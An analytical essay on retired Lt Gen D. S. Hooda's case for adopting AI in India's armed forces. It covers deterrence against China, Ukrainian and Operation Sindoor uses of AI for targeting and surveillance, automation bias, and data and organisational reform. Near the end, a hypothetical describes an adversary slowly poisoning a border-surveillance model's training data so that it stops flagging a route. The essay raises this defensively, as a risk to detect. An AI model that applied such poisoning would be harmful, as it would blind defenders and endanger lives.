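# D. S. Hooda on adopting artificial intelligence in the Indian armed forces

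## Who Hooda is and why he says India must adopt military AI

Deependra Singh Hooda is a retired lieutenant general of the Indian Army who writes about military strategy and technology. He once headed the army's Northern Command, which covers Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh, on the borders with Pakistan and China. In 2019 he wrote a national security paper for the Congress party, then in opposition, and by early 2023 he was Senior Fellow for Military Strategy at the Delhi Policy Group, a New Delhi think tank. He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) is already available and that India's harder task is to absorb it. Absorbing a technology means getting units to use it well, through data, training, organisation and doctrine (a force's agreed way of fighting and using its equipment).

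Hooda set this out most fully in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Indian Military*, a policy brief of 16 February 2023 (Hooda 2023). He accepted that the forces could simply add a few elementary applications, but argued that anything more would require them to change how they manage data, connect their networks and train their people. He concluded that the bigger challenge was "not the availability of technology but how to harness it".

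His other writing treats AI as one technology among several. *From Mountains to Microchips* (May 2023), a brief on deterrence between India and China, discusses AI alongside hypersonic missiles, cyber operations and quantum technology. *Harnessing Commercial Technology for Future Wars* (September 2024) looks at Ukraine and what armies can gain from private companies' drones, satellite links and software. Hooda has also written newspaper columns, including one in the Deccan Herald in July 2023 and several in The Tribune. His Tribune column *Drones are changing war and India must catch up*, from the spring of 2025, never mentions AI but makes a familiar argument: "Technology sans doctrine is of little use." He wrote *The real drone war is yet to come* for the same paper about two months after Operation Sindoor, India's four-day conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. It mentions AI once, in a line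 about rifle sights.

The criticism underlying Hooda's argument predates the AI brief. In an article on a drone strike in Jammu and Kashmir, The Wire noted that he and Happymon Jacob, a strategic affairs scholar at Jawaharlal Nehru University, had criticised the military for concentrating on major weapons platforms at the expense of robotics, AI, and cyber and electronic warfare.

In the February 2023 brief, Hooda described AI as still "narrow", meaning that it could outperform a person only at a tightly defined and structured task. That description is now out of date, because large language models handle translation, programming, analysis and planning within a single system. Armed forces have begun to adopt them. IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications* describes Chinese military trials of such models to speed up decisions, and a "Virtual AI Commander" to which Chinese officers can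 submit their plans during exercises.

### The bodies India had already created

The Indian government had been organising for military AI for five years when Hooda wrote. In February 2018 the Department of Defence Production, which oversees arms manufacture within the Ministry of Defence, formed a task force on the "Strategic Implementation of AI for National Security and Defence". The task force reported that June, and its recommendations led in 2019 to two new bodies, whose membership and duties Hooda describes.

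The Defence AI Council (DAIC), headed by the defence minister, is supposed to meet twice a year to guide the operating framework for AI, policy changes and structural support. Its members are the chiefs of the army, navy and air force, the defence secretary, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, and people from industry, academia and the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's military research body. The Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA), headed by the Secretary (Defence Production), runs projects and has its own budget. Its members come from the services, state-owned defence companies, the DRDO, academia and industry. DAIPA sets standards for developing and delivering AI projects, and works with the groups that will use AI systems to review plans for adopting them.

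Hooda's list of council members does not include the Chief of Defence Staff (CDS), India's senior military post, responsible for joint work among the three services, because the first CDS took office only in January 2020. The gap matters to Hooda, who would put the CDS and a new joint directorate at the centre of the effort. Civilians head both the council and the agency, though both include soldiers, and the agency answers to the official in charge of production. This structure is well suited to getting systems built, but it is up to the services to determine whether a brigade or a squadron can use them.

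On 11 July 2022, Defence Minister Rajnath Singh launched 75 newly developed AI products at the ministry's first "AI in Defence" symposium in New Delhi. Singh said India needed a "timely infusion" of AI and big data to avoid falling behind in technology. The figure of 75 doesn't show how many units had the products, had trained with them, or had data the software could read. When Hooda returned to the launch in May 2023, he immediately raised what he saw as a remaining problem, that the services kept their data in separate silos.

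Hooda called the measures "reasonable steps" at the ministry's level but warned that adoption would be "patchy and suboptimal" unless the military itself prepared for the technology. The army has since launched a digitisation plan under the slogan "boots to bytes", with 100 Indian-made apps, according to The Tribune's *Army embraces AI revolution, launches ‘boots to bytes’ plan*. Manoj Joshi describes an army display that included a mapping and situational awareness platform, facial recognition software and a device that warns drowsy drivers.

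Hooda's main argument in the February brief is that India must adopt military AI because other countries are doing so. He cites the US Department of Defense's 2018 AI strategy, which warned that failure to adopt AI would leave the United States with irrelevant legacy systems, and China's 2017 plan, which aims to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. He writes that militaries that do not adopt AI will end up technologically inferior. The brief does not explain how this inferiority would harm India, but Hooda did so three months later.

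### The argument from deterrence

India's joint military doctrine puts preventing war through deterrence first among its national military objectives. Hooda argues that India has relied on deterrence by denial against China. This means discouraging an attack by convincing the adversary that it would fail, rather than by threatening punishment afterwards. He attributes India's success so far to geography and conventional strength.

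The Himalayan watershed runs along much of the Line of Actual Control (LAC), the disputed line between Indian-held and Chinese-held territory. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) would find it extremely difficult to launch major operations across the watershed. At sea, India's location gives it a dominant position in the Indian Ocean. The Chinese navy is growing fast, but to operate there it would have to overcome weaknesses in air cover, communications, hunting submarines and tracking activity at sea.

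India's conventional strength adds to the obstacle. The Indian Army has a powerful deployment along the LAC. The Indian Air Force flies from airfields in the plains, while Chinese aircraft in Tibet must take off from high-altitude bases, where thin air reduces the fuel and weapons they can carry. In May 2023 Hooda also judged that the Chinese navy could not seriously challenge the Indian Navy in the Indian Ocean. Together, these advantages give Beijing reason to fear that it would not win decisively.

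New technology could weaken both supports. Hooda lists hypersonic weapons, unmanned systems, electronic warfare, quantum technology and tools for manipulating perception, and says some of them could help China overcome the physical barriers India has relied on. His two concrete examples are naval. In December 2019 China reportedly sent a fleet of underwater drones into the Indian Ocean to gather data useful for detecting submarines. In 2022 it launched the *Zhu Hai Yun*, a semi-autonomous mother ship with an AI operating system that can reportedly launch, recover and coordinate up to 50 uncrewed aircraft, boats and submersibles. He gives no comparable example for the mountains, which are a far more formidable barrier, so his evidence that the barriers are weakening is stronger for the ocean than for the LAC.

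Hooda sees the individual weapons as part of a Chinese concept of future war. China's defence white paper of 2019 described war as moving towards "informationised" forms, in which networks and information decide the outcome, with "intelligentised" warfare on the horizon. Chinese researchers explain the newer term as integrated war on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive arenas, based on intelligent weapons and a network of connected devices. The PLA has been exploring ways to fight such a war: attrition by intelligent swarms, mobile warfare across several domains, AI-based confrontation in space, and "cognitive control" operations. The whole concept relies on AI, which is why AI has a larger part in Hooda's account of China than in his account of India's present defences.

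Hooda argues that if the technology gap widens the gap in military capability, China may come to feel it has a decisive edge. It might then be tempted to use force for a quick victory, or to continue what he calls "salami-slicing", taking territory in pieces too small to start a war. Even without open force, it could keep up the pressure through limited incursions along the LAC and cyber operations that are hard to trace. He adds that autonomous systems make the use of force more likely because they reduce the loss of life in fighting, and that they could speed up escalation once a crisis begins.

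India cannot close its gap with China through spending. Hooda grants that India may always be catching up, and he recommends developing specific technologies that neutralise China's advantages and make its leaders doubt how a war would end. This is a useful rule for choosing systems because it favours those that help India spot and blunt an attack over those that merely match a Chinese programme. AI for surveillance fits the rule well, since Hooda says elsewhere in the brief that tracking an adversary's movements better and responding faster is itself a deterrent. But he does not say in the brief which technologies should come first. His 2025 columns partly set priorities for drones, calling for long-range strike drones to make up for India's limited stock of conventional missiles, but he has published no such ranking for AI.

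### From a technology gap to the use of force

The weakest step in this argument is the inference that a Chinese lead in technology would make China more willing to fight, and Hooda's own brief contains the best reason to doubt it. He cites the scholar Christopher Chyba, who argues that a state's ability to alter strategic stability with a new technology depends on more than the technology's readiness. It also depends on money, organisation, and how much the technology disrupts existing military practice or the standing of the people who run it. Hooda concludes that adoption "is not merely the possession of technology" and applies this point to India, but it applies to China as well.

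Much of Hooda's evidence for the Chinese lead concerns the technology China has rather than what its forces can do with it. He relies on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's Critical Technology Tracker, which ranks countries by their high-impact research. China ranked first in four of six categories covering defence, space, robotics and transport. But India ranked among the top five countries in nine of ten categories covering AI, computing and communications, and Hooda still finds it slow to adopt military technology. A high ranking is therefore weak evidence of what either country's military units can do.

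Hooda also has some evidence from China's military reorganisation. In 2015 China began to restructure the PLA, replacing seven military regions with five theatre commands and creating a Strategic Support Force to combine space, cyber, electronic and psychological operations. (China dissolved that force in 2024 and divided up its work.) Absorption requires reorganisation and new operating concepts, and China had done more of this than India. But an army exploring a concept has not shown that it can carry it out at 4,000 metres against a prepared opponent, and China has not fought a major war since 1979.

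Hooda quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who says deterrence occurs when a potential aggressor realises that his forces cannot achieve their battlefield objectives. On that view, a widening gap in AI does little to weaken deterrence until it is large enough to let an army cross the Himalayas and stay supplied on the other side. Until then, conventional strength still matters. In IANS's *AI may shape future wars, but victory will depend on soldiers* (2026), Rajnath Singh, who had launched the 75 products four years earlier, also calls conventional capabilities indispensable even as AI transforms warfare.

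China does not need a technological lead to make small incursions. Hooda writes that China could "continue" with salami-slicing, and the deadly clash between Indian and Chinese troops in the Galwan valley in June 2020 happened while both of India's traditional advantages were intact. A technology gap might make such episodes more frequent, but closing it would not necessarily end them.

In Hooda's favor, deterrence depends on what an adversary believes. Chinese leaders might mistake possessing AI for having adopted it, and start a war that their forces were not ready to win. Hooda notes that overconfidence can cause deterrence to fail. This version of the step in his argument survives Chyba's objection because it requires only that Beijing believe it has an edge. But the evidence for such a belief is thin. Hooda cites commentaries in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, about India's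 inability to fight a powerful China, and concedes that some of them may be meant for Chinese readers.

The claim that a technology gap would make China readier to use force is plausible but unproven. The case for adopting AI mostly doesn't depend on it. If India's safety relies on China doubting that an attack would succeed, India has reason to preserve that doubt however willing Beijing is to take risks. AI that helps a commander on the Line of Actual Control see an attack coming would help do that, but only if the commander's units could use it. Launching the technology in New Delhi doesn't show that they can.

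## What AI should do, and what commanders should keep deciding

Before an army can train its units to use AI, it has to choose what AI will do. Hooda stresses four uses: surveillance, combining many sources into one picture, decision support (software that offers options to a commander, who still decides) and targeting. Most of his examples come from Ukraine, where private companies, many of them American, supplied the software.

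### The Ukrainian cases

Surveillance feeds the other three uses. Drones, satellites and ground sensors produce more footage than analysts can watch, so software picks out vehicles and people and tracks them across images. Hooda argued in May 2023 that this gives commanders a live view of an adversary's movements. Such software is hard to reuse on a different front. Hooda warned in his February brief that desert data is irrelevant to an algorithm meant for high altitude.

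In the Deccan Herald in July 2023, Hooda described how Ukraine's Delta system fuses information from battlefield sensors, American commercial satellites, social media posts and human sources. Starlink satellite terminals carry the result down to the lowest level, so a small unit at the front doesn't have to wait for headquarters to pass it on. Hooda does not call Delta itself AI, and a shared digital map is useful without AI, but AI matters more as the volume of information grows. In his spring 2025 column for The Tribune, he argued that an army with thousands of drones in the air would need a network of this kind just to cope with the information.

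Hooda (2024) writes that the American company Primer supplied tools that translate large volumes of Russian communications and highlight the statements relevant to the battle. Clearview AI, also American, compares photographs of faces with a database of 40 billion images taken from the internet. Hooda reports that it had helped Ukraine identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. Ukraine used the technology partly to identify the dead. It published a searchable database to rebut Russian denials of heavy casualties, and it traced soldiers' social media profiles and sent pictures of the bodies to their families. Hooda classes this as information warfare and does not discuss whether India should do the same.

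Palantir's software draws on satellite images, drone footage, open sources and reports from the ground to present commanders with military options. It also identifies high-value targets, which Ukrainian forces then hit with drones or guided munitions. An option that comes with coordinates and a drone already overhead is close to an order, so decision support is hard to separate from targeting here.

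Hooda wrote in September 2024 that Palantir was responsible for most of Ukraine's targeting. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has made the same claim, but he has an interest in doing so. The claim also leaves open whether the software finds targets, ranks them or only passes them on, and how often Ukrainian officers reject its suggestions.

His figures for drones also need care, because the most favourable one is a forecast. Russian jamming had cut the hit rate of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video, to between 30 and 50 per cent. Hooda reported a prediction that AI-operated drones could reach about 80 per cent, since a drone that can guide itself needs no radio link for an enemy to jam. At that rate, a hundred hits would take 125 drones instead of 200 to 333. But Russia also found a way around jamming that needs no AI, by controlling drones through fibre-optic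 cables. Hooda noted in a 2025 column that observers credited those drones with driving Ukrainian forces out of Kursk that March.

The same column cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, that tactical drones account for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems. The estimate covers equipment, not casualties, and people were flying most of the drones. The evidence from Ukraine is therefore much stronger for drones than for AI, and it supports AI most strongly for sorting information.

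### Operation Sindoor and after

India's first large test of military AI came in May 2025, and most public information about it comes from one army briefing. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) reports the account of Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had earlier run the army's information systems. The army used about 23 applications to build a common picture of operations, intelligence and logistics, and AI combined the data from many sensors and sources. AI tools, including small language models, helped assess threats, analyse intelligence and summarise the previous three hours' events. A joint control centre used heat maps to decide where to send resources.

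Two applications supported targeting more directly. One, built by the army and the India Meteorological Department, forecast the weather up to 72 hours ahead, deep into Pakistani territory, which helped artillery fire accurately at long range. The other collated electronic intelligence, using a model the army had trained on about 26 years of data. Sahni said it could track Pakistan's sensors, their frequencies, their movements and the units they belonged to with over 90 per cent accuracy. He did not explain what counted as accurate. If the figure means correct identifications, up to one in ten was wrong, and an officer choosing targets would want to know whether the software had missed real radars or reported ones that did not exist.

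These are largely the uses Hooda had recommended, and Sahni said that humans stayed in the loop throughout. But the briefing is the army's own account of its success. It includes no example of an officer rejecting an AI assessment and no comparison with how long the same work took before.

The line between AI and ordinary networking is also blurred, so a count of applications is a poor measure of how much AI the army uses. Peri (2025), in *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor*, describes how the army's Akashteer system linked its air defences to the air force's command network, and the two worked together against volleys of Pakistani drones, at one point more than 600 at once. He never calls this AI. But according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of the army staff, included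 Akashteer when he listed the Indian-built applications behind the army's shift to data and AI in February 2026.

The work has since spread beyond the army. Sahni expected a military large language model to be working by about April 2026. In October 2026 the joint staff, HQ IDS, signed an agreement with the Indian company Sarvam for AI projects across all three services. IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) says the projects will focus on decision support, target acquisition and data fusion, and that people will keep oversight of operational decisions.

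### Explainability and performance

Oversight is difficult when nobody can see how a system reached its answer. Hooda noted in February 2023 that many AI systems are black boxes, and that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had a programme to make them more explainable. But he argued that making a system transparent can limit its ability to reach the best decision, and that AI would never have beaten the champions of chess and Go by playing like a human.

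Chess and Go have fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and every game ends in a result that nobody disputes. A program can play itself millions of times and learn from the results, and if it wins with a move that looks absurd, the win shows that the move was sound. In war, the adversary hides his forces and develops new ones, and historians may argue for decades about who won. Commanders therefore have no comparable record of wins to justify trusting a strange recommendation in battle. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, goes further and claims that algorithmic patterns cannot determine the outcome of a war. The case for caution does not need so broad a claim, since software can recognise a radar without predicting a war.

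An explainable system does not have to think like a person, either. In *Automation Bias in Military Decision-Making* (2026), Dhruva Shaw, a researcher at the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies in New Delhi, proposes that a display which labels an aircraft hostile should also give the reasons, such as speed above Mach 2, altitude below 500 feet, and no reply to the signal that identifies friendly aircraft. An operator can check those reasons against what he knows, regardless of how the software weighed them. Chess engines already do something similar when they choose a move no grandmaster would have chosen and show the moves they predict will follow.

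Hooda is right that making AI explainable can reduce its accuracy. A model may weigh so many factors that any short explanation leaves out most of what produced the answer, and a simpler model that people can follow may be less accurate. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how easily users can check the results. A gunner doesn't need to know how a weather model works if its forecasts have been right all month. But if AI recommends a strike on a building, an error may come to light only afterwards, when nobody can reverse it. The Week's *Thinking faster in future wars* (2026) calls a force that cannot explain or audit its AI "brittle", which fits the strike far better than the weather forecast. Hooda asked for more debate within the military on the right balance, and the stakes of each use are a better starting point than chess.

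### Escalation and the cost of delay

Hooda wanted strict ethical guidelines for military AI, but he did not want them to unduly delay its adoption and leave India behind its adversaries. Three months later, in a May 2023 brief, he gave several reasons for going slowly. He warned that machines could override human control and accidentally escalate a crisis, especially where forces lacked strict fail-safes. Deepfakes and propaganda could hide each side's intentions and red lines from the other. Autonomous weapons would make it harder to say who was accountable for a breach of the laws of war.

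Hooda saw that China could be tempted to use force more readily as machines replace soldiers, and the same applies to India. Peri quotes the Chief of Defence Staff, General Anil Chauhan, saying in August 2025 that governments had become more inclined to use force because short conflicts could now achieve political objectives. Chauhan added that precision strikes do little collateral damage and so lower the cost of war. He was talking about precision weapons, but AI that finds targets faster and more accurately would lower the cost further.

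Operation Sindoor offers some reassurance. Peri judges that both sides managed escalation well, with less nuclear signalling than in earlier conflicts. Chauhan attributed India's room to fight to its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, its choice of terrorist infrastructure as the target, its decision not to seize territory, and Pakistan being the first to hit military targets. Most of those were political choices made by people with time to think, so the conflict is little guide to a crisis in which software on both sides is choosing responses within seconds.

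Hooda's two positions are compatible if the delay applies to the right systems. Fail-safes and field tests are worth waiting for when a system can fire or nominate targets, but much less so when it forecasts the weather or schedules repairs. Hooda never says which delays he considers undue. By his own argument, a rule that prevents accidental escalation protects deterrence, so he should not count the delay it causes simply as time lost to China.

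### Human judgement and automation bias

India's senior officers want both faster decisions and human judgement, and these aims conflict. IANS's *CDS General Anil Chauhan calls for faster decisions in AI driven battlespace* reports Chauhan pressing for speed in April 2026. Lieutenant General Rana, who heads the command that manages India's nuclear weapons, told NDTV (2026) that military leaders should focus on digitisation and "AI-driven decision-making". He was speaking about the military in general and did not propose letting AI decide on nuclear use.

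Shinghal argued for pausing. In his February 2026 speech, he told of a commander whose system recommended an immediate strike with high confidence. The commander asked, "What does the machine not know?" A civilian evacuation had begun minutes earlier and was not yet in the system's data, so the system had taken the civilians for enemy troops. Shinghal named no place, date or unit, so the story is best read as a teaching scenario. It still illustrates a real weakness, since a high probability score reflects only the data the system has.

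Rediff's *AI in Defence* reports that, to apply this principle, he called for writing human control into law. The law would sort military functions into those AI may assist, those in which it may make recommendations, and those that must always remain human decisions. This is more useful than a general promise to keep humans in the loop, because the services would have to name the decisions reserved for humans. Air defence will be the hardest function to classify. Shaw points out that India's Russian-made S-400 missile system may have only seconds to react, so its crew may have to run it in automatic mode and step in only to stop a launch. The human decision then comes earlier, when a commander switches that mode on.

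Shivane (2026), a retired lieutenant general, argues that as the time between finding a target and hitting it shrinks, so does the room for human oversight. He wants AI to give commanders an advantage without taking over operational control. Manvendra Singh, a politician in the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party and a defence editor, is more hostile to military AI. In ThePrint's *AI integration for military is risky business*, he argues that the human mind is far more capable in combat than AI could ever be, and that soldiers must keep a monopoly over combat. His worry about dependence on AI is reasonable, but he offers no evidence for the comparison. He also welcomes the upgrade of India's SPYDER air defence missiles. In 2019 an Indian SPYDER unit shot down an Indian helicopter at Budgam, in Kashmir, which Shaw attributes to human error and failed identification procedures, not to AI.

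Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person is willing to disagree with the machine. Shaw writes about automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence. It produces errors of commission, when an operator acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when an operator misses a threat because the system raised no alert. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system classified the aircraft as missiles and the operators did not override it in time.

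Another of Shaw's cases weakens his argument. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. By Shaw's account, the ship's system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew expected an attack and believed it was descending. The crew needed to trust its instruments more, whereas Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a satellite warning of an American nuclear launch in 1983, was right to doubt his. Commanders need to know when a particular system is likely to be wrong, and they won't learn that by habitually deferring to it or distrusting it.

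Two of Shaw's arguments are particularly relevant to India. He cites research showing that thin air above 14,000 feet impairs attention and complex reasoning, and infers that tired soldiers in Ladakh or on the Siachen glacier will rely on whatever the screen shows. This is plausible, although his Indian combat scenarios are hypothetical. His second argument, about incentives, is stronger. A commander who overrides the software and fails may have to answer for ignoring intelligence, while one who follows it into a mistake can say that the system showed a valid target. Shinghal expressed the same worry when he said that a machine's 90 per cent accuracy gives a commander "a moral buffer". Shaw wants the law to protect any commander who overrides AI on reasonable grounds.

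India has a framework for trustworthy military AI, Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI), which Chauhan and the head of the DRDO launched on 17 October 2024. DRDO (2024) lists its five principles as reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework sets risk-based criteria for judging systems, and the accompanying guidelines give developers and evaluators specific measures for meeting them. This answers part of Hooda's call for ethical guidelines, though the transparency principle is somewhat at odds with his doubts about explainability.

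ETAI is mainly about how to build and assess a system. Shaw objects that it does not help a major in the field to doubt one, and that even a reliable system can lead its users to trust it too much. Sixteen months after the launch, Shinghal was still calling for the army to certify AI-enabled systems as it would certify weapons, and to test them amid battlefield smoke, dust and deception. Shaw also proposes testing operators in simulator exercises where the AI labels a neutral target as hostile with high confidence, and any trainee who fires without checking fails.

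## Preparing data, organisation, doctrine and people

The plan Hooda set out in February 2023 starts with data and networks. Even operators who have learned to question what their screens show depend on both.

### What the technology needs

A machine-learning model learns from examples, so its training data must resemble the data it will process in use. Hooda notes that military data comes from many sources, and that someone has to clean, convert and combine it before a model can learn from it. The data also needs labels. The *Primer on Artificial Intelligence for Armed Forces* (2020), by the joint staff at HQ IDS, said that technology could not yet replace labelling by hand. Models can now do much of the labelling, but people still have to check it.

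Systems then have to exchange the data, which requires common standards, software interfaces that let one program request data from another, and networks that join the army, navy and air force. Hooda also expected much of the processing to happen at the edge, meaning at or near the user, because units must be able to make decisions on a contested battlefield. An adversary could use AI to look for weak points in Indian systems and corrupt their data, so he called for encryption, firewalls and secure storage.

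An invented example shows how each of these can fail. Suppose the army trains a model to spot people crossing the border, using footage from the Rajasthan desert, then uses it at a post 4,500 metres up in Ladakh.

The first problem is the data. The model was trained on images of people against sand, but in Ladakh the images show snow, dark rock and men in padded clothing that hides much of their body heat from a thermal camera. It misses a patrol among the boulders and raises an alarm over a herd of wild asses. The operator gets no warning of these errors, because the model's confidence scores may be as high as they were in the desert. Fixing this requires footage from Ladakh in every season, labelled by people who know the ground.

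The army doesn't have enough of that footage, so it asks the air force for drone video. Because the two services lack a common standard, they record times and map positions differently, and one patrol appears on the map as two, a kilometre apart. A commander might send troops to meet the second patrol, which doesn't exist.

Computing is the next problem. The post sends its video to a data centre in the plains over a link so weak that the software has to compress the footage until a distant man is only a few grey dots. When jamming cuts the link, alerts arrive twenty minutes late or not at all. A computer at the post would solve this, but it needs power and protection from the cold, and it may only be able to run a smaller, less accurate model. HQ IDS said in 2020 that where units could not run AI at the edge, the processing would have to happen further back, which would require better networks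 in the field. It also admitted that the forces had "very limited network connectivity".

Corrupted data is the hardest failure to detect. Suppose the adversary sends unarmed herders along one route every night for two months. Operators mark each alert as a false alarm, engineers retrain the model on those marks, and the model stops flagging movement there. Soldiers at the post would think it had improved, because the false alarms had stopped. Encryption wouldn't help, since every file is genuine. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, recommends cryptographic hashes, which show whether anyone has altered a file, but those would miss the problem too. The army would have to send its own soldiers along the route from time to time to check whether the model still detected them.

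### The strategy and the directorate

Hooda wanted the Chief of Defence Staff to oversee an AI strategy and Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff to set up a Directorate of Artificial Intelligence. The strategy would set out goals, the broad uses of AI and the scale of each, and would cover ethics, reorganisation, the workforce, and cooperation with industry and universities. The directorate would start with three sections, each meant to fix a specific problem.

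The policy section would work with the service headquarters to survey AI of military value, pick what the forces could adopt within a reasonable time, and move it from development into operational use. It would also stop the three services from running duplicate programmes.

The data section would have the biggest job. In 2023 the services did not share their data, and not all of it was machine-readable. The section would put data from sensors, drones, satellites and ground systems into central repositories and work towards joining the services' networks. Hooda wanted this data to be "platform and environment-agnostic", meaning that it should not depend on particular hardware or software. Any service's computers should be able to read footage from Ladakh, but the footage still has to be collected there because of the problem he warned about with desert data.

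The acquisition section would leave most purchases to the services but approve the expensive ones, checking that they followed policy and met technical and ethical standards. It would also write a faster buying procedure for AI.

HQ IDS had already made many of these proposals in its 2020 primer. It called for a policy at the top of the armed forces, a single network, a common database for matters that concern all three services, and rules requiring everyone involved to share data. It also proposed a Tri-Services AI Committee to coordinate projects and avoid duplication. Hooda's main addition was a permanent office. Committee members have other jobs, so they can agree that ten years of radar recordings should be labelled but may not see the work through. HQ IDS had described most of these problems three years before Hooda did, so a lack of ideas was probably not what held the forces back.

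The strategy has since been drawn up, at least in part. Pubby (2026), in *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare*, reported in March on an AI policy that HQ IDS had prepared for the three services. The policy adopts lethal autonomous weapons, drone swarms, AI-powered cyber operations and predictive battlefield analytics, while retaining "meaningful human oversight". In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, Bose, a research intern at Security Risks Asia, reviews what appears to be the same policy. According to Bose, it covers data infrastructure, secure networks, cloud computing, training, ethics and work with industry. These are most of the subjects Hooda had raised.

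Bose says, however, that the policy gives few details on timelines, budgets or how to measure success. Bose also wants more guidance on data quality and on how the services' systems will work together, and more attention to attacks that manipulate algorithms. These gaps would hurt the post in Ladakh. Neither Pubby nor Bose credits Hooda with the policy, and HQ IDS was calling for one before he wrote.

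There is no public sign of the directorate. In December 2024, a serving army officer with a background in intelligence was still proposing an organisation chart to fit AI into HQ IDS (Datt, 2024).

The silos have lasted too. Gowri, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies, wrote in late 2025 that all of India's defence and intelligence organisations were building their AI "in silos" and needed common standards for exchanging data. That slightly overstates the separation, since the army's and air force's air defence networks had worked together during Operation Sindoor that May, but linking those networks doesn't give a surveillance model in Ladakh access to air force video.

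Newer projects could help or hinder data sharing. The army has shown an AI cloud platform called EKAM, which LexisNexis describes as indigenous and air-gapped (cut off from outside networks). This protects the army's data from intruders but makes it harder to share with the navy. HQ IDS's agreement with Sarvam is more promising. IANS reports that it gives all three services the same foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks) and the same mapping and perception systems, so that one service can use lessons from another's projects. But the shared models can be trained only on data that the services agree to release, and any flaw in them will affect all three services at once.

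### The risk of a new bottleneck

Hooda wanted central data repositories, whereas HQ IDS, in its 2020 primer, preferred to let each service structure and process its own data on a common network. HQ IDS thought this would be easier to build because the services operate in such different environments. There is a good case for this approach, since a submariner can identify a strange noise in a sonar recording that an official in Delhi probably couldn't. A central store would also give an adversary one very valuable target.

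HQ IDS expected sharing to become easier once each service had structured its data, but Hooda found silos in 2023 and Gowri found them again in 2025. The services had little reason to spend time making their data useful to others. It would be sensible for the directorate to set and enforce formats and access rules, while the services collect, label and store the data. Soldiers in Ladakh, for example, could then label their own footage in a form that air force computers can read.

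The acquisition section is the most likely bottleneck. It would add an approval to a buying process that Hooda calls "extremely time-consuming", and it would work alongside DAIPA, which already sets standards for AI projects. Cost is also a poor guide to which programmes need checking. A cheap application may nominate targets, and the small ones that units build themselves are probably the most likely to use incompatible formats. The directorate would do better to check every programme's data format quickly and look closely at programmes that could lead to a strike, with a deadline for both checks.

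The services would also have to accept its authority. In autumn 2025 Rajnath Singh was still reassuring them that "jointness" would not erase their identity, according to a headline in DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2025).

### A Futures Directorate and a joint command

In May 2023 Hooda proposed a Futures Directorate under the Chief of Defence Staff, with a scope wider than AI. Half of it would study emerging technologies and plan how to bring them into the forces, and the other half would develop a doctrine for a war fought with them. He did not explain how it would divide the work with the AI directorate he had proposed three months earlier, whose policy section would also choose technologies to adopt.

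Hooda also suggested combining cyber, space, electronic and information warfare under a joint command. To disable an enemy's drones, for example, India might need satellites to find the control stations, jammers to cut the radio links and hackers to get into the software. A single commander could time these actions. India already had a Defence Cyber Agency and a Defence Space Agency. The military had wanted full commands, but Hooda thought even these smaller bodies would help the services develop the capabilities together.

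India is moving slowly towards joint theatre commands, which would put all the forces in a region under one commander. China made that change in 2015. According to a March 2026 Hindi headline in DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2026), Air Marshal Ashutosh Dixit promised that the "dream" of theatre commands would soon come true.

Planning for new technology has moved faster. Tech Observer's *India outlines quantum technology strategy for Army, Navy and Air Force* reports that General Chauhan released a framework in January 2026 for adopting quantum technology across the three services. In March the defence minister released Defence Forces Vision 2047, which Ikigai Law's *Defence Dispatch* (2026) describes as a roadmap for jointness and future warfighting. A Futures Directorate might well have written both documents. Its harder task would be to ensure that the people planning to buy a technology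 also work out how to use it in combat.

### Why Hooda insists on doctrine

Hooda explains the need for doctrine best when he writes about drones. A drone crew can spot a target and direct fire onto it in minutes or seconds. If the crew's commander has to ask a distant headquarters for permission, the target will have moved before the answer comes. Solving this requires a rule about who may order the strike, rather than a better drone. In his spring 2025 column for The Tribune, Hooda argued that constant surveillance forces troops to disperse and hide, makes mass surprise attacks difficult, and requires local commanders to act more on their own initiative.

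The army would therefore have to fundamentally change how it fights. Hooda wanted the air force to develop doctrines for pairing drones with piloted aircraft, so that drones scout, jam and do other risky jobs while pilots carry out strategic strikes. It would also need a layered defence to detect, disrupt and destroy drones that attack in large numbers. The navy would use drones as strategic strike weapons, pair them with its crewed fleet and rethink how it protects coasts and harbours. Ukraine's naval drones had shown both the opportunity and the danger by sinking Russian warships and forcing much of the Black Sea fleet to move to safer ports.

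Hooda thought simply handing drones to existing units would waste much of the drones' value. He wanted specialised drone units in all three services, and more units for electronic warfare and for shooting down drones. Ukraine had raised more than 60 special drone strike units in 2023.

General Chauhan, too, had called for doctrinal clarity on drones, in a speech of 10 March 2025 that opens Hooda's column. That July the army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, announced drone platoons, which put dedicated drone crews inside existing infantry battalions. This goes further than issuing equipment but stops short of the independent drone groups that Ukraine also created.

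Progress on doctrine for AI has been slower. In the foreword to the 2020 primer, Vice Admiral R. Hari Kumar, then head of HQ IDS, wrote that the headquarters would prepare a joint AI doctrine "once sufficient traction is built". *AI in the Indian Armed Services* (2021), an article in the journal of the Centre for Land Warfare Studies, found that service and joint doctrines contained little or nothing about AI, although all three services were already using it in some form. Six years after the promise, HQ IDS has a policy but there is no public sign of the doctrine. Even if a policy says that AI will help to find targets, an artillery commander still needs doctrine on what to do when the AI and his own observer disagree.

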